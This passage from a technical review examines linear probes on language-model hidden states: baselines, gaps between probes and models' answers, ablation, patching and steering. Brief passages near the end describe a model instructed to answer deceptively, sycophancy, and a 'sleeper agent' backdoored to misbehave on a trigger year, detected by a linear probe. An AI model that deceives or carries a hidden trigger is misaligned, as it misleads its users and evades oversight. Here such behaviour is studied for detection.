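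Text baselines can also be unfairly weak when they have too few training examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF scored 0.836 for toxicity with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a comparison at 500 would have exaggerated what the hidden states add. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training by measuring how much better a probe separates possibly seen questions from unseen ones than text features do. In simulations with nothing to detect, a test based on this difference gave false alarms 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit with a few hundred examples, so baseline accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison.

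A baseline is also an estimate with its own error. When Braun ran a revised method on real language models, only one result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. That p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline correction.

### A minimum set of controls

Someone who only wants a working spam filter needs honest held-out accuracy and little else. The claim that a model already contains a distinction needs more, and the claim that the model uses that distinction needs experiments that change the hidden states. For the claim about what the model contains, the studies above suggest at least the following:

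1. Test on texts from a source that the classifier has not seen, and report the score for always choosing the most common class. Choose the layer and all other settings without the test data.
2. Train a classifier on the text alone with the same labels and splits, and tune it as carefully as the probe.
3. Train the same probe on several randomly initialised copies of the model. Include copies that keep the trained word vectors, if the claim is about the layers above them.
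4. Repeat all these comparisons with different numbers of labels, or report description lengths. A lead that appears with a few dozen labels supports the strong form much better than one that needs thousands.
5. If words, positions or topics recur between the training and test sets, give them arbitrary labels and report how well the probe learns those. This matters most when the probe is non-linear.

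## Why does a classifier on hidden states often beat the model's own answer?

The classifier seems to win mainly because it learns from far more labels than the model gets in its prompt. Badly matched label words and unclear prompts account for some of the rest. In three studies from 2026, linear probes beat the models' own answers by 7 to 62 percentage points. Such a gap could mean that the model contains a distinction its answers don't show, which would support the strong form of the feature extraction view. But the probe could also have learned the distinction from its labels, which these studies rarely give to the model when it answers.

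### Three studies of the gap

*Structured but Silent* is about requests to AI assistants. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether the assistant must look something up outside the request, whether it must compute something, and whether it must change something, such as a booking. The three labels together make eight classes. For example, a request to set an alarm for 17:15 needs no lookup or computation but does change something.

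The researchers trained one linear probe per label on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state of the last prompt token, and used another 160 to choose the layers. They tested the probes on 920 new requests and asked the same models to classify those requests in words. The prompt contained full definitions of the labels and four solved examples. The table shows the percentage of requests with all three labels correct. The text classifier learned from the same 1,600 requests but used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

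| Model | Probes | Model's own answers | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.4 | 86.0 |

The gap between the probes and the model's own answers is larger when all three labels must be correct. In Llama, the probes beat the answers by 18.5 points on lookup, 8.5 on computation and 1.2 on changes, an average of 9.4 points. The joint gap is 26 points because an error on any one label makes the whole example count as wrong.

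The 220 misleading requests mentioned earlier have wording that suggests a wrong label. One of them mentions a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for a number that the request itself contains, so it needs no lookup despite the word "current". The probes got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 39% for the best text classifier, so they evidently use something beyond surface cues. But they scored 30 to 34 points lower than on the main test, so some of their accuracy on that test probably came from wording. The study doesn't report the models' own answers to the misleading requests, so it's unclear whether the probes beat those answers too.

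*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest gap between probes and the models' own answers. It uses 80 items from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. In each item, a short story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered "Yes" or "No" and were right 35% to 53% of the time. Linear probes on the hidden states scored 97% to 100%, although Ding and Zhang had trained them only on stories that agree with common sense.

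Pairing each question with its reverse, such as "Does A cause B?" with "Does B cause A?", tests whether the probes detect the direction of cause and effect. A probe that detected only the story would give both questions the same answer. For comparison, random directions in the space of hidden states scored 55% to 66%.

A further test used 30 pairs and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the main direction along which the paired hidden states differ reduced the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions by 96%. Removing a direction built from nonsense stories reduced it by 32%, and removing a random direction had no clear effect.

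The controls make it unlikely that the direction is an accident, but it may not represent causation. Ding and Zhang concede that the probe's label partly coincides with the question's format, so the probe may have learned which of two things is mentioned first. The probe also depends heavily on the question's wording. When they trained a separate probe for each of five wordings, the probes averaged 98% and Qwen2.5-7B's answers 61%. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67%, which reduces their lead over the model's answers from 37 points to 6.

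Qwen2.5-7B seems to have trouble with these yes/no questions in general. Its answers were right only 54% of the time on stories that agree with common sense and 50% of the time on stories that contradict it. The gap would probably be larger if the answers fell back on common sense, which is the paper's explanation.

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) tested models that read images of documents and found that probes on the hidden states were more accurate than the models' own answers. The four yes/no tasks include deciding whether a marked region is a title and whether a word in an image has a given spelling. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the probes scored 70% to 93% and the model's answers 54% to 68%. Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B showed the same pattern.

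Two features of the design favour the probes. Each probe result is the highest test score across all layers. The tasks also contain only examples that a smaller Qwen model had answered wrongly, and these were probably harder than average for the larger Qwen model too.

### Do the label words point in the wrong direction?

When a model answers by choosing between label words, it is applying a linear classifier to its last hidden state, using the direction between those words' output vectors. Some of the gap can come from this direction being a poor fit for the task. Hidden Calibration, the nearest-average rule described earlier, did better than the label words by using a direction fitted to labelled examples instead.

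In a rough comparison based on Ding and Zhang's figures, a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B reached 95% in cross-validation on commonsense stories, while the model's "Yes" and "No" answers reached 54%. Both methods are linear classifiers of a last-layer state, so the gap suggests that the label words use a poor direction, a poor threshold or both. The comparison depends on the quality of the probe's label, though, because the probe solved an easier problem if it learned to recognise the form of the question.

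Applying the unembedding vectors to earlier layers didn't help. It scored at most 58% on the stories that contradict common sense, while probes on the same layers were nearly perfect. But training shapes only the last layer to work with the unembedding vectors, so a low score at earlier layers is not surprising.

*Structured but Silent* also makes answering harder for the model by asking for letter codes. The model must answer "A" if the request contains everything needed and "E" if it requires a lookup. The direction between these two letters is unrelated to lookups until the prompt gives them that meaning, so the model has to move its hidden state along an arbitrary direction, while a probe can use whatever direction already separates the classes.

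### Does the model favour one answer?

Some of the models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* gave the same answer to nearly every question. On the stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "Yes" every time, Mistral-7B 95% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 19% of the time. The correct answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of these stories, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 47.5% whatever its hidden states contain.

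Calibration can correct this if the margin between "Yes" and "No" is higher for the stories where "Yes" is correct. Ding and Zhang fitted such a correction to Qwen2.5-7B and found that the log-odds separated the two classes of their calibration data perfectly, with the boundary at about −6.15 instead of 0. They dismiss the result as an artefact. A badly placed threshold would produce this result, but "Yes" was the correct answer to every test question in that experiment, so any lower threshold would have raised the score.

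A bias towards one label seems to matter less in ordinary sentiment classification. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the movie-review sentences of SST-2. With minimal prompts, classifying by the label words scored 69.2%, and calibration raised this only to 70.3%. Prompts with instructions scored 85.4% without calibration.

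### Does the prompt leave the task unclear?

The same study compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three datasets. A minimal prompt contains the text and a cue for the label. An instruction prompt also describes the task and lists the possible labels. Most of the prompts came from earlier work or were modelled on it. The study used three Llama models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

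With minimal prompts on AG News, the four label words had probabilities between 0.005% and 0.025% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Only the ratios between these probabilities affect the classification, and the same prompts classified well over half of the news stories correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. So the researchers go too far when they argue that decisions based on such small values are more or less random. Low probabilities are still a useful warning sign, because across prompts for this model, the probability of the label words had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy.

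How researchers read the model's answer can matter even more than the prompt. When they searched the generated text for a label, accuracy on SST-2 was 73% with instructions but 4% with minimal prompts, because the model usually went on to write about the movie. Some reported gaps between probes and answers may therefore come from answers that contain no label.

Instructions didn't always help. On AG News, they lowered the label-word accuracy of all three base models. Adding two solved examples per class helped most consistently.

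The study also trained a linear probe on every layer. On SST-2 and AG News, the type of prompt made little difference to the middle-layer probes, which suggests that an unclear prompt mainly affects the step from hidden state to answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, instructions clearly improved the middle-layer features of Llama 3.1 8B. Solving an exam question takes more computation than recognising a topic, and the model may need the task specified before it starts.

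The probes' accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell towards chance in the last layers, at least partly because the probes there were badly fitted. The label words are themselves a linear classifier of the last layer, and they scored 69% to 85% on SST-2. The best linear classifier on that layer must do at least as well.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* gives an extreme example of how wording can affect a model's answers. On stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-72B answered 69% of plain questions about the cause correctly, but only 24% when the question asked about the "real" cause. However, "No" is a defensible answer to whether smoking really prevents lung cancer, even after a story in which it does. This ambiguity doesn't affect the probe, because its labels define which answer counts as correct.

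### Did the probe simply have more labels?

The 1,600 training requests in *Structured but Silent* each have three binary labels with balanced classes, so the labels contain 4,800 bits of information. The labels in the prompt's four solved examples contain 12 bits. The prompt's definitions add a good deal of information, but the model has to apply them in one pass because the prompt forbids explanations and the researchers turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode.

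The text classifier in the table above gives an idea of how much the labels are worth. It uses no language model, yet it beats the models' own answers by 17 to 32 points. One can split the gap into two parts:

$$\text{probe} - \text{answer} = (\text{probe} - \text{text classifier}) + (\text{text classifier} - \text{answer})$$

For Llama, this is 26.0 = 8.0 + 17.9, up to rounding. The first part compares two classifiers that have the same labels but different features. The second part measures the gain from labels without hidden states, and it makes up between 65% and 83% of the gap in the four models. This share only approximates the labels' contribution, since the probe and the text classifier may learn different things from them. Still, most of the gap can be explained without hidden knowledge in the model.

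Reasonable people might also draw some of the definitions' distinctions differently. For example, booking the first available slot counts as a plain lookup, while finding the most recent winner counts as computation because it requires putting several records in order. With 200 training requests per class, a probe can learn where the annotators put such boundaries. The study breaks the answers down by label only for Llama. Llama's answers were most accurate on whether a request changes something, which is defined by a simple rule about verbs with a list for each class. They were least accurate on lookups, which have the longest definition and several special rules.

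The choice of examples made this harder. The four examples cover only four of the eight classes, and three of them require a lookup. None shows a request that needs no lookup and changes nothing, such as an ordinary trivia question. *Structured but Silent* acknowledges the unequal access and limits its conclusion to these prompts.

A probe trained on labels can also learn to recognise where a text came from, as with the safety classifiers described earlier. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns of the same problem in probes for types of reasoning. Half of the training requests in *Structured but Silent* have a mild form of this problem, because several classes each come from a single benchmark. The other half and 720 of the 920 test requests avoid it because every scenario includes all eight classes. Format is therefore unlikely to explain most of the probes'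 accuracy.

Ding and Zhang's probes learned from only 160 labelled prompts. They can't have learned the facts of the later stories from these labels, since those facts contradict common sense. But they did learn which of two questions belongs to which class, whereas the model gave its plain answers without seeing any examples.

A fair comparison would train the model's answers on the same labels as the probe. Kawasaki and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 32B to answer each of their four tasks, which have 75,000 to 100,000 training examples each, and then measured the answers and new probes again. The accuracies, in percent, were:

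| Task | Answers before | Probe before | Answers after | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 96.6 |
| Spelling of a word | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 84.4 |
| Parts of a page | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 72.2 |

Fine-tuning trains the model on labels, which the original probe had also learned from. It closed 98% of the gap between the model's answers and the original probe for colours and shapes, 64% for parts of a page, 54% for spelling and 45% for charts. Fine-tuning only some of the layers worked better. The best version for each task closed at least 80% of the gap, although this figure is slightly optimistic because the best of ten versions was chosen by test score.

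Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning all layers is not enough to remove the gap. The remaining gap may be due to how they trained the model. They used a very low learning rate and only about 490 updates on most tasks. Training fewer layers gave better answers, which suggests that the model with all layers fine-tuned had not reached its best accuracy. Longer training at several learning rates would help settle this.

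Other comparisons with equal labels also reduce or reverse the gap. In the earlier results for RoBERTa-large, prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the label-word answers directly, did better on average than a linear head on frozen states from a prompt. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so this doesn't show that the original label words were good classifiers. But it doesn't support the idea that answering in words is inherently less accurate than reading the hidden states. Hidden Calibration kept a large lead with equal labels, but only over methods that could hardly learn from those labels.

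### When the model's own answer is as good or better

On easy tasks, a few examples in the prompt can bring the model's own answer close to a trained classifier in accuracy. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using its label words, scored 95.1% on SST-2 with a minimal prompt and two solved examples per class. That is nearly as high as the best heads on Llama-3.2-3B described earlier, which learned from labelled SST-2 data. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted model is larger and its instruction tuning may have included SST-2. A model that learned a task during training may need very few labelled examples in its prompt.

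A better question can also remove the gap. When Ding and Zhang asked the models to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse arrow, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-7B were right every time, and Qwen2.5-14B was right 95% of the time. The correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for the first option could have helped. That preference probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Qwen2.5-7B chose A less than 40% of the time when A read "Yes" followed by the same causal claim.

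In their most carefully controlled test, Ding and Zhang found no gap between a probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own yes/no answers. They wrote six kinds of story that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations, with 24 stories of each kind, and both methods were right on all of them. When they left two similar kinds of story out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of these fell to 8%, while the accuracy of the model's answers stayed at 100%.

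Visible reasoning helps too. On stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B answered 11% of questions about the "real" cause correctly. Adding a few solved examples with written reasoning raised this to 79%, and taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 83%. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 10% to 74% with the examples, but majority voting lowered its score to 69%. Since the correct answer was always "Yes", the examples may partly have taught the models to follow the story and say "Yes". Ding and Zhang instead attribute the improvement to a general rule that the examples convey.

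Written reasoning also produces hidden states after the question, which a probe on the question alone can't use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied such states into runs where the model had to answer directly. Most copies failed to recover the correct answer, but some succeeded.

Stronger models can do well without labelled training data. In the Google DeepMind comparison described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt made slightly fewer weighted errors than the best classifier on its hidden states. *Structured but Silent* also used prompted models to check its data. Claude Sonnet 5 was given the definitions and assigned all three labels to each of the 220 misleading requests without seeing the intended ones. The researchers kept only requests where its labels matched theirs, so its accuracy on this set is 100% by construction and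 is little evidence of how often it would be right in general. But the check does show that a strong model could apply the written definitions to all of these requests, while the probes on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 1,600 requests, got 60% of them right.

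## Does the model use the information that the classifier reads?

Sometimes it does, but a probe's accuracy can't show this. High accuracy means that a classifier can recover a label from the hidden states, not that the model's own output depends on the same information. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing. To test whether the output does depend on it, researchers change the hidden states or the training data and observe the effect on the output.

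### A feature that is decodable but idle

Suppose that a last-layer hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the second is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. If $u_{\text{pos}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{neg}} = (-1, 0)$, the margin between the label words is twice the first entry. A probe with weights (0, 1) identifies the tense of every review, but changing the second entry doesn't affect this margin. It might affect the margin between other words, such as "was" and "is".

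Now let the second entry be another copy of the sentiment, so that positive reviews are at (1, 1) and negative ones at (−1, −1). The same probe now classifies sentiment perfectly, and so does the model, but they use different entries. Test accuracy can't reveal this because the two copies always agree.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in a real model. When the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its last layer identified the correct answer 74% of the time, out of about 50 candidates. There were no later layers to use this information, and the unembedding vectors gave a different answer a higher score.

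At earlier layers, many non-linear steps separate the hidden state from the output, and only an experiment can show which directions matter.

### Training where the property is useless

One approach is to make sure in advance that a property can't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, about 70,000 of them, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses, and did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. For a recurrent network that averages its states, the probe accuracies in percent were:

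| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of the information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. With random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even then, holding tense constant in training made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy.

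The filter for tense was imperfect, agreeing with the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in an artificial task, where the network had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. A probe could still tell, with accuracy well above chance, whether a string contained a "c". Smaller networks kept less of this information, so a network with spare capacity may retain details simply because nothing in training penalises keeping them.

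Language models are harder to test in this way because almost any property of a text helps to predict some next word. Researchers therefore have to ask whether the model uses a property for a particular output.

### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the hidden states of a trained model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
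2. Remove the probe's direction $w$ from every hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always choosing the most common class.
4. Pass the changed states through the rest of the model and measure its output.
5. Remove equally many random directions from the original states, and compare the damage.

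They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and measured how often the model still predicted the word at each position. The model could see the word in its input, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
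|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase more accurately than it finds grammatical relations, but removing phrase starts did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage. BERT may still use phrase boundaries to some extent. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point.

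The first row is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions also removes most other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties with two methods that change the states less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average state and the average of all the others. LEACE removes all linear information about a property while changing the states as little as possible.

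For grammatical relations, mean projection and LEACE each removed only 41 directions and still reduced the probe's accuracy to 14%. Word accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, compared with about 94% when random directions were removed. In the rerun of the original method, word accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing random directions reduced it even further, to 4.7%. The original method also failed this comparison with random removal for the 45 parts of speech. So BERT does seem to use grammar to predict words, but much less of its accuracy depends on grammar than the first experiment suggested.

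Removing a property to test whether the model uses it can give misleading results. This also removes whatever correlates with the property, which can by itself cause a drop in performance. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignored the property either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the model may hold a second copy or compute the answer by another route.

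In more recent removal experiments, probes and models also relied on partly different features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for true and false statements on Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked these twice, once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from both lists flipped between 13% of the answers (with 16 features) and 27% (with 54). Removing equally large sets from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

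The features on both lists were bound to influence the answer, since the second ranking selects for that. The 6% is more informative because it shows that a large weight in the probe is a poor guide to influence on the model. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the tests used the other half, the gap was narrower (12.2% against 8.5%). Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, it flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False".

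A probe's direction can also have no special influence. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines small networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes recovered many task variables from the networks' states, but removing the probes' directions often did about as little harm as removing random directions.

### Replacing a hidden state

Removal tests whether the model needs some information. Activation patching tests whether the information is enough to change the answer. A researcher runs the model on two texts, say a positive and a negative review, and copies part of the first text's hidden state $h_1$ into the second run. To copy only the part along a probe's direction $w$, one replaces $h_2$ with

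$$h_2 + \frac{(h_1 - h_2) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and lets the model continue. In the example with two copies of the sentiment, a probe with weights (0, 1) changes (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the answer stays negative. A probe with weights (1, 1) changes it to (1, 1), and the answer becomes positive, although half of that probe's weight is on the idle copy. A successful patch therefore shows that something along the direction matters, but the probe may be reading other things too.

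*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* runs Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to answer immediately. In the second run, it replaces the whole hidden state of the last prompt token with the state of one reasoning token from the same layer of the first run, then lets the model answer. It repeats this for every reasoning token, around 200 per question.

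At the layers used for the main results, 17% of the copies led to the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. The direct runs, without copying, were right 46% and 52% of the time, so copying lowered accuracy on average. Still, about 96% of the questions had at least one state that produced the right answer. Some of these successes must be luck, since there were so many attempts. In Qwen, 46% of copies succeeded on tasks with two possible answers, compared with 22% on the others.

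Linear probes distinguished the successful states from the failed ones on held-out questions, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The shuffled-label control described earlier showed that position in the reasoning explains little of this. A probe trained on one task also worked to some extent on others, with an average area of 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen.

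The labels in this study are causal because each one records how a state affected the model's answer, but the probe's direction may not be the part of the state that caused the effect. To find a direction that changes answers, the study averaged each question's successful states, subtracted half the average of its failed ones, and rotated the direct run's hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, higher than with written reasoning (69% and 77%). This shows that one suitable hidden state is often enough for the model to answer correctly, although the method can't be used to solve new questions because sorting the states requires the correct answers.

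When the study averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared, with accuracies of 46% and 50%. So a single probe can recognise successful states across a task's questions, even though the average direction doesn't produce correct answers to them.

### Why the best probe may be a poor steering direction

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction $w$ to the hidden state, giving $h + \alpha w$, and check whether the output changes as expected. The probe's weights can be a bad choice for $w$ when features are correlated, even though they seem the natural one.

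Suppose that sentiment $s$ is 1 or −1, formality $f$ is 2 or −2, and the hidden state is $(s + f,\ f)$.

| Review | $h$ | First entry | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Positive, informal | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Negative, formal | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Negative, informal | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along the first entry. No threshold on the first entry classifies all four reviews correctly, because formality also affects that entry. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the formality and classifies all four correctly.

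For steering, the mean difference is better. Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), to the negative formal review gives (3, 2), which is the positive formal review. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), gives (2, 1), which also changes the sentiment from −1 to 1 but lowers the formality from 2 to 1. This side effect comes from the second weight, which the probe needs to cancel noise.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two,

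$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ describes how the entries vary together within each class. A small $\lambda$ cancels correlated noise, and a very large one gives the mean difference. To make the comparison fair, they measured every direction's effect at the strength where it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

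Sadeghi and Becker used three current models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes had areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

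A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the one along which the classes differ. In the copying study, the median cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen for the probes that recognise successful states, where 1 would mean the same direction. The weights also varied more with the choice of training questions than the direction of the class difference did.

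Other behaviours don't all follow this pattern. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference on Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression was slightly better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations in new data, but the mean difference was better at steering. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim, the mean difference detected best and a logistic regression with learned attention steered best. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last words, so averaging over all tokens may have weakened the mean difference used for steering. The mean difference that detected best used only the last token, and Bajwa and Poesio didn't try steering with it.

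Their study also shows that the effect of steering depends on which behaviour is measured. Steering with the mean difference easily made the model judge an ordinary conversation to be high-stakes, but hardly changed what the model wrote in such conversations. Another model rated the high-stakes content of these responses at most 2.4 out of 10, up from 1.7 without steering. High-stakes conversations were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. By layer 20, the model may already have finished most of the computation that depends on whether a conversation is high-stakes.

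Steering can also fail altogether. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including a correctness probe's weights and the mean difference. None consistently improved the model's success on held-out questions, although the tests were small.

### When causal use matters

Someone who only wants labels doesn't need the model to use what the classifier reads. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024. A linear detector, built from simple questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous, recognised the triggered behaviour with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99. Such a warning system is useful if it works on new cases, whether or not the model uses the information it reads.

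Showing how the model does the task requires an intervention, with random directions of the same size as a control. The strong form of the feature extraction view doesn't depend on showing this, because it can be true even if the model ignores the distinction when it produces a particular answer. Successful interventions still support the view, because if the head had learned the distinction from its own labels, there would be no reason to expect the model's output to change. How easily a probe learns a property may also hint at whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites one study in which properties with shorter description lengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions, but another in which the features that probes read best were not the ones that mattered most in fine-tuning.

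## Does task knowledge sit in the model, the prompt or the classifier?

Task knowledge usually sits in more than one of the three. The pretrained model supplies features that make some classes easy to pick out, the labels or the prompt determine which class to pick out, and fine-tuning may add features that the model lacked. How much each contributes differs a lot between tasks. Researchers estimate these contributions by giving several systems the same test and calculating the differences between their scores.

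### Splitting a score into differences

We can answer most of this question with five scores. $R$ is the score for a classifier on the raw input with no language model, $N$ for a linear probe on a randomly initialised model, $P$ for the same probe on the pretrained model, $A$ for the pretrained model's answer to a prompt, and $F$ for its answer after fine-tuning.

| Difference | What it is meant to measure | What else can produce it |
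|---|---|---|
| $N - R$ | What the architecture does to the input before any training | More features to fit, or a different format of input |
| $P - N$ | What pretraining adds, for this probe and this many labels | Easier recognition of particular words |
| $P - A$ | Usable information that the answer leaves out | The probe's labels, a bad prompt or a bad threshold |
| $F - P$ | What changing the weights adds to the features | Non-linear use of features that were already there |
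| $F - A$ | The whole effect of fine-tuning | Labels, answer format and new features together |

The equation $F - A = (F - P) + (P - A)$ holds for any numbers, so it is not evidence that each difference is attributed to the right source. Each difference also depends on the classifier and the number of labels, so using a stronger classifier on the raw input can remove most of the model's apparent contribution.

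The prompt has no row of its own because it can affect both $A$ and $P$. In the earlier comparison of prompts, prompt type mainly affected $A$ for sentiment and news topics, but also affected $P$ for exam questions.

### A "reasoning" gap in small models

*TART* (Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues, 2023) made an early split of this kind to study why few-shot prompting does worse than fine-tuning given the same labelled examples. It called $F - P$ the representation gap and $P - A$ the reasoning gap, and measured both on six two-class tasks, including sentiment and spam. The reasoning gap made up as much as 79% of the total. The models had only 125 to 560 million parameters, so these numbers are dated.

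$P - A$ measures how much better logistic regression uses a set of labelled examples than the model does when given them in its prompt. Calling this "reasoning" overstates it, because no step involves drawing a conclusion about the text.

Their remedy makes this clearer. Bhatia and colleagues trained a separate transformer with 22 million parameters on nothing but artificial logistic regression problems, drawn afresh each time:

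$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha\, w \cdot x_i)$$

To classify real texts, this module takes the language model's hidden states for the labelled examples, compressed to 16 numbers each, along with their labels, and predicts the label of a new text. On artificial problems, its probabilities came within 2% of those from a logistic regression fitted to each problem. The module is a learned substitute for fitting a head, and "readout" would be a better name for the gap.

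The module still beat few-shot prompting by 18.4 points across 14 tasks and came within 3.1 points of full fine-tuning. Since it was trained without any text, everything it used to recognise spam came from the hidden states and the labels.

The 79% is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how well the probe is tuned. Suppose that fine-tuning scores 85%, prompting 60% and a probe 80%. The readout then accounts for 20 of the 25 points, or 80%. If tuning the probe's penalty raises its score to 83%, the share becomes 92% with no change to the language model. A second measurement in the same study avoids part of this problem by training one probe before fine-tuning and another after it. The difference between their scores measures how much fine-tuning improved the features, and it came to about 27% of fine-tuning's total gain.

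### Relations between two shapes

The fullest set of differences for current models comes from engineering drawings. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) converted sketches from a public dataset into text, listing the lines, circles and other shapes with their coordinates but leaving out the annotations of how the shapes relate. The task is to choose the relation between two given shapes from eight classes, including parallel, tangent, concentric and none. This is quite different from classifying reviews, but it has the advantage that an ordinary classifier can also use the numbers directly.

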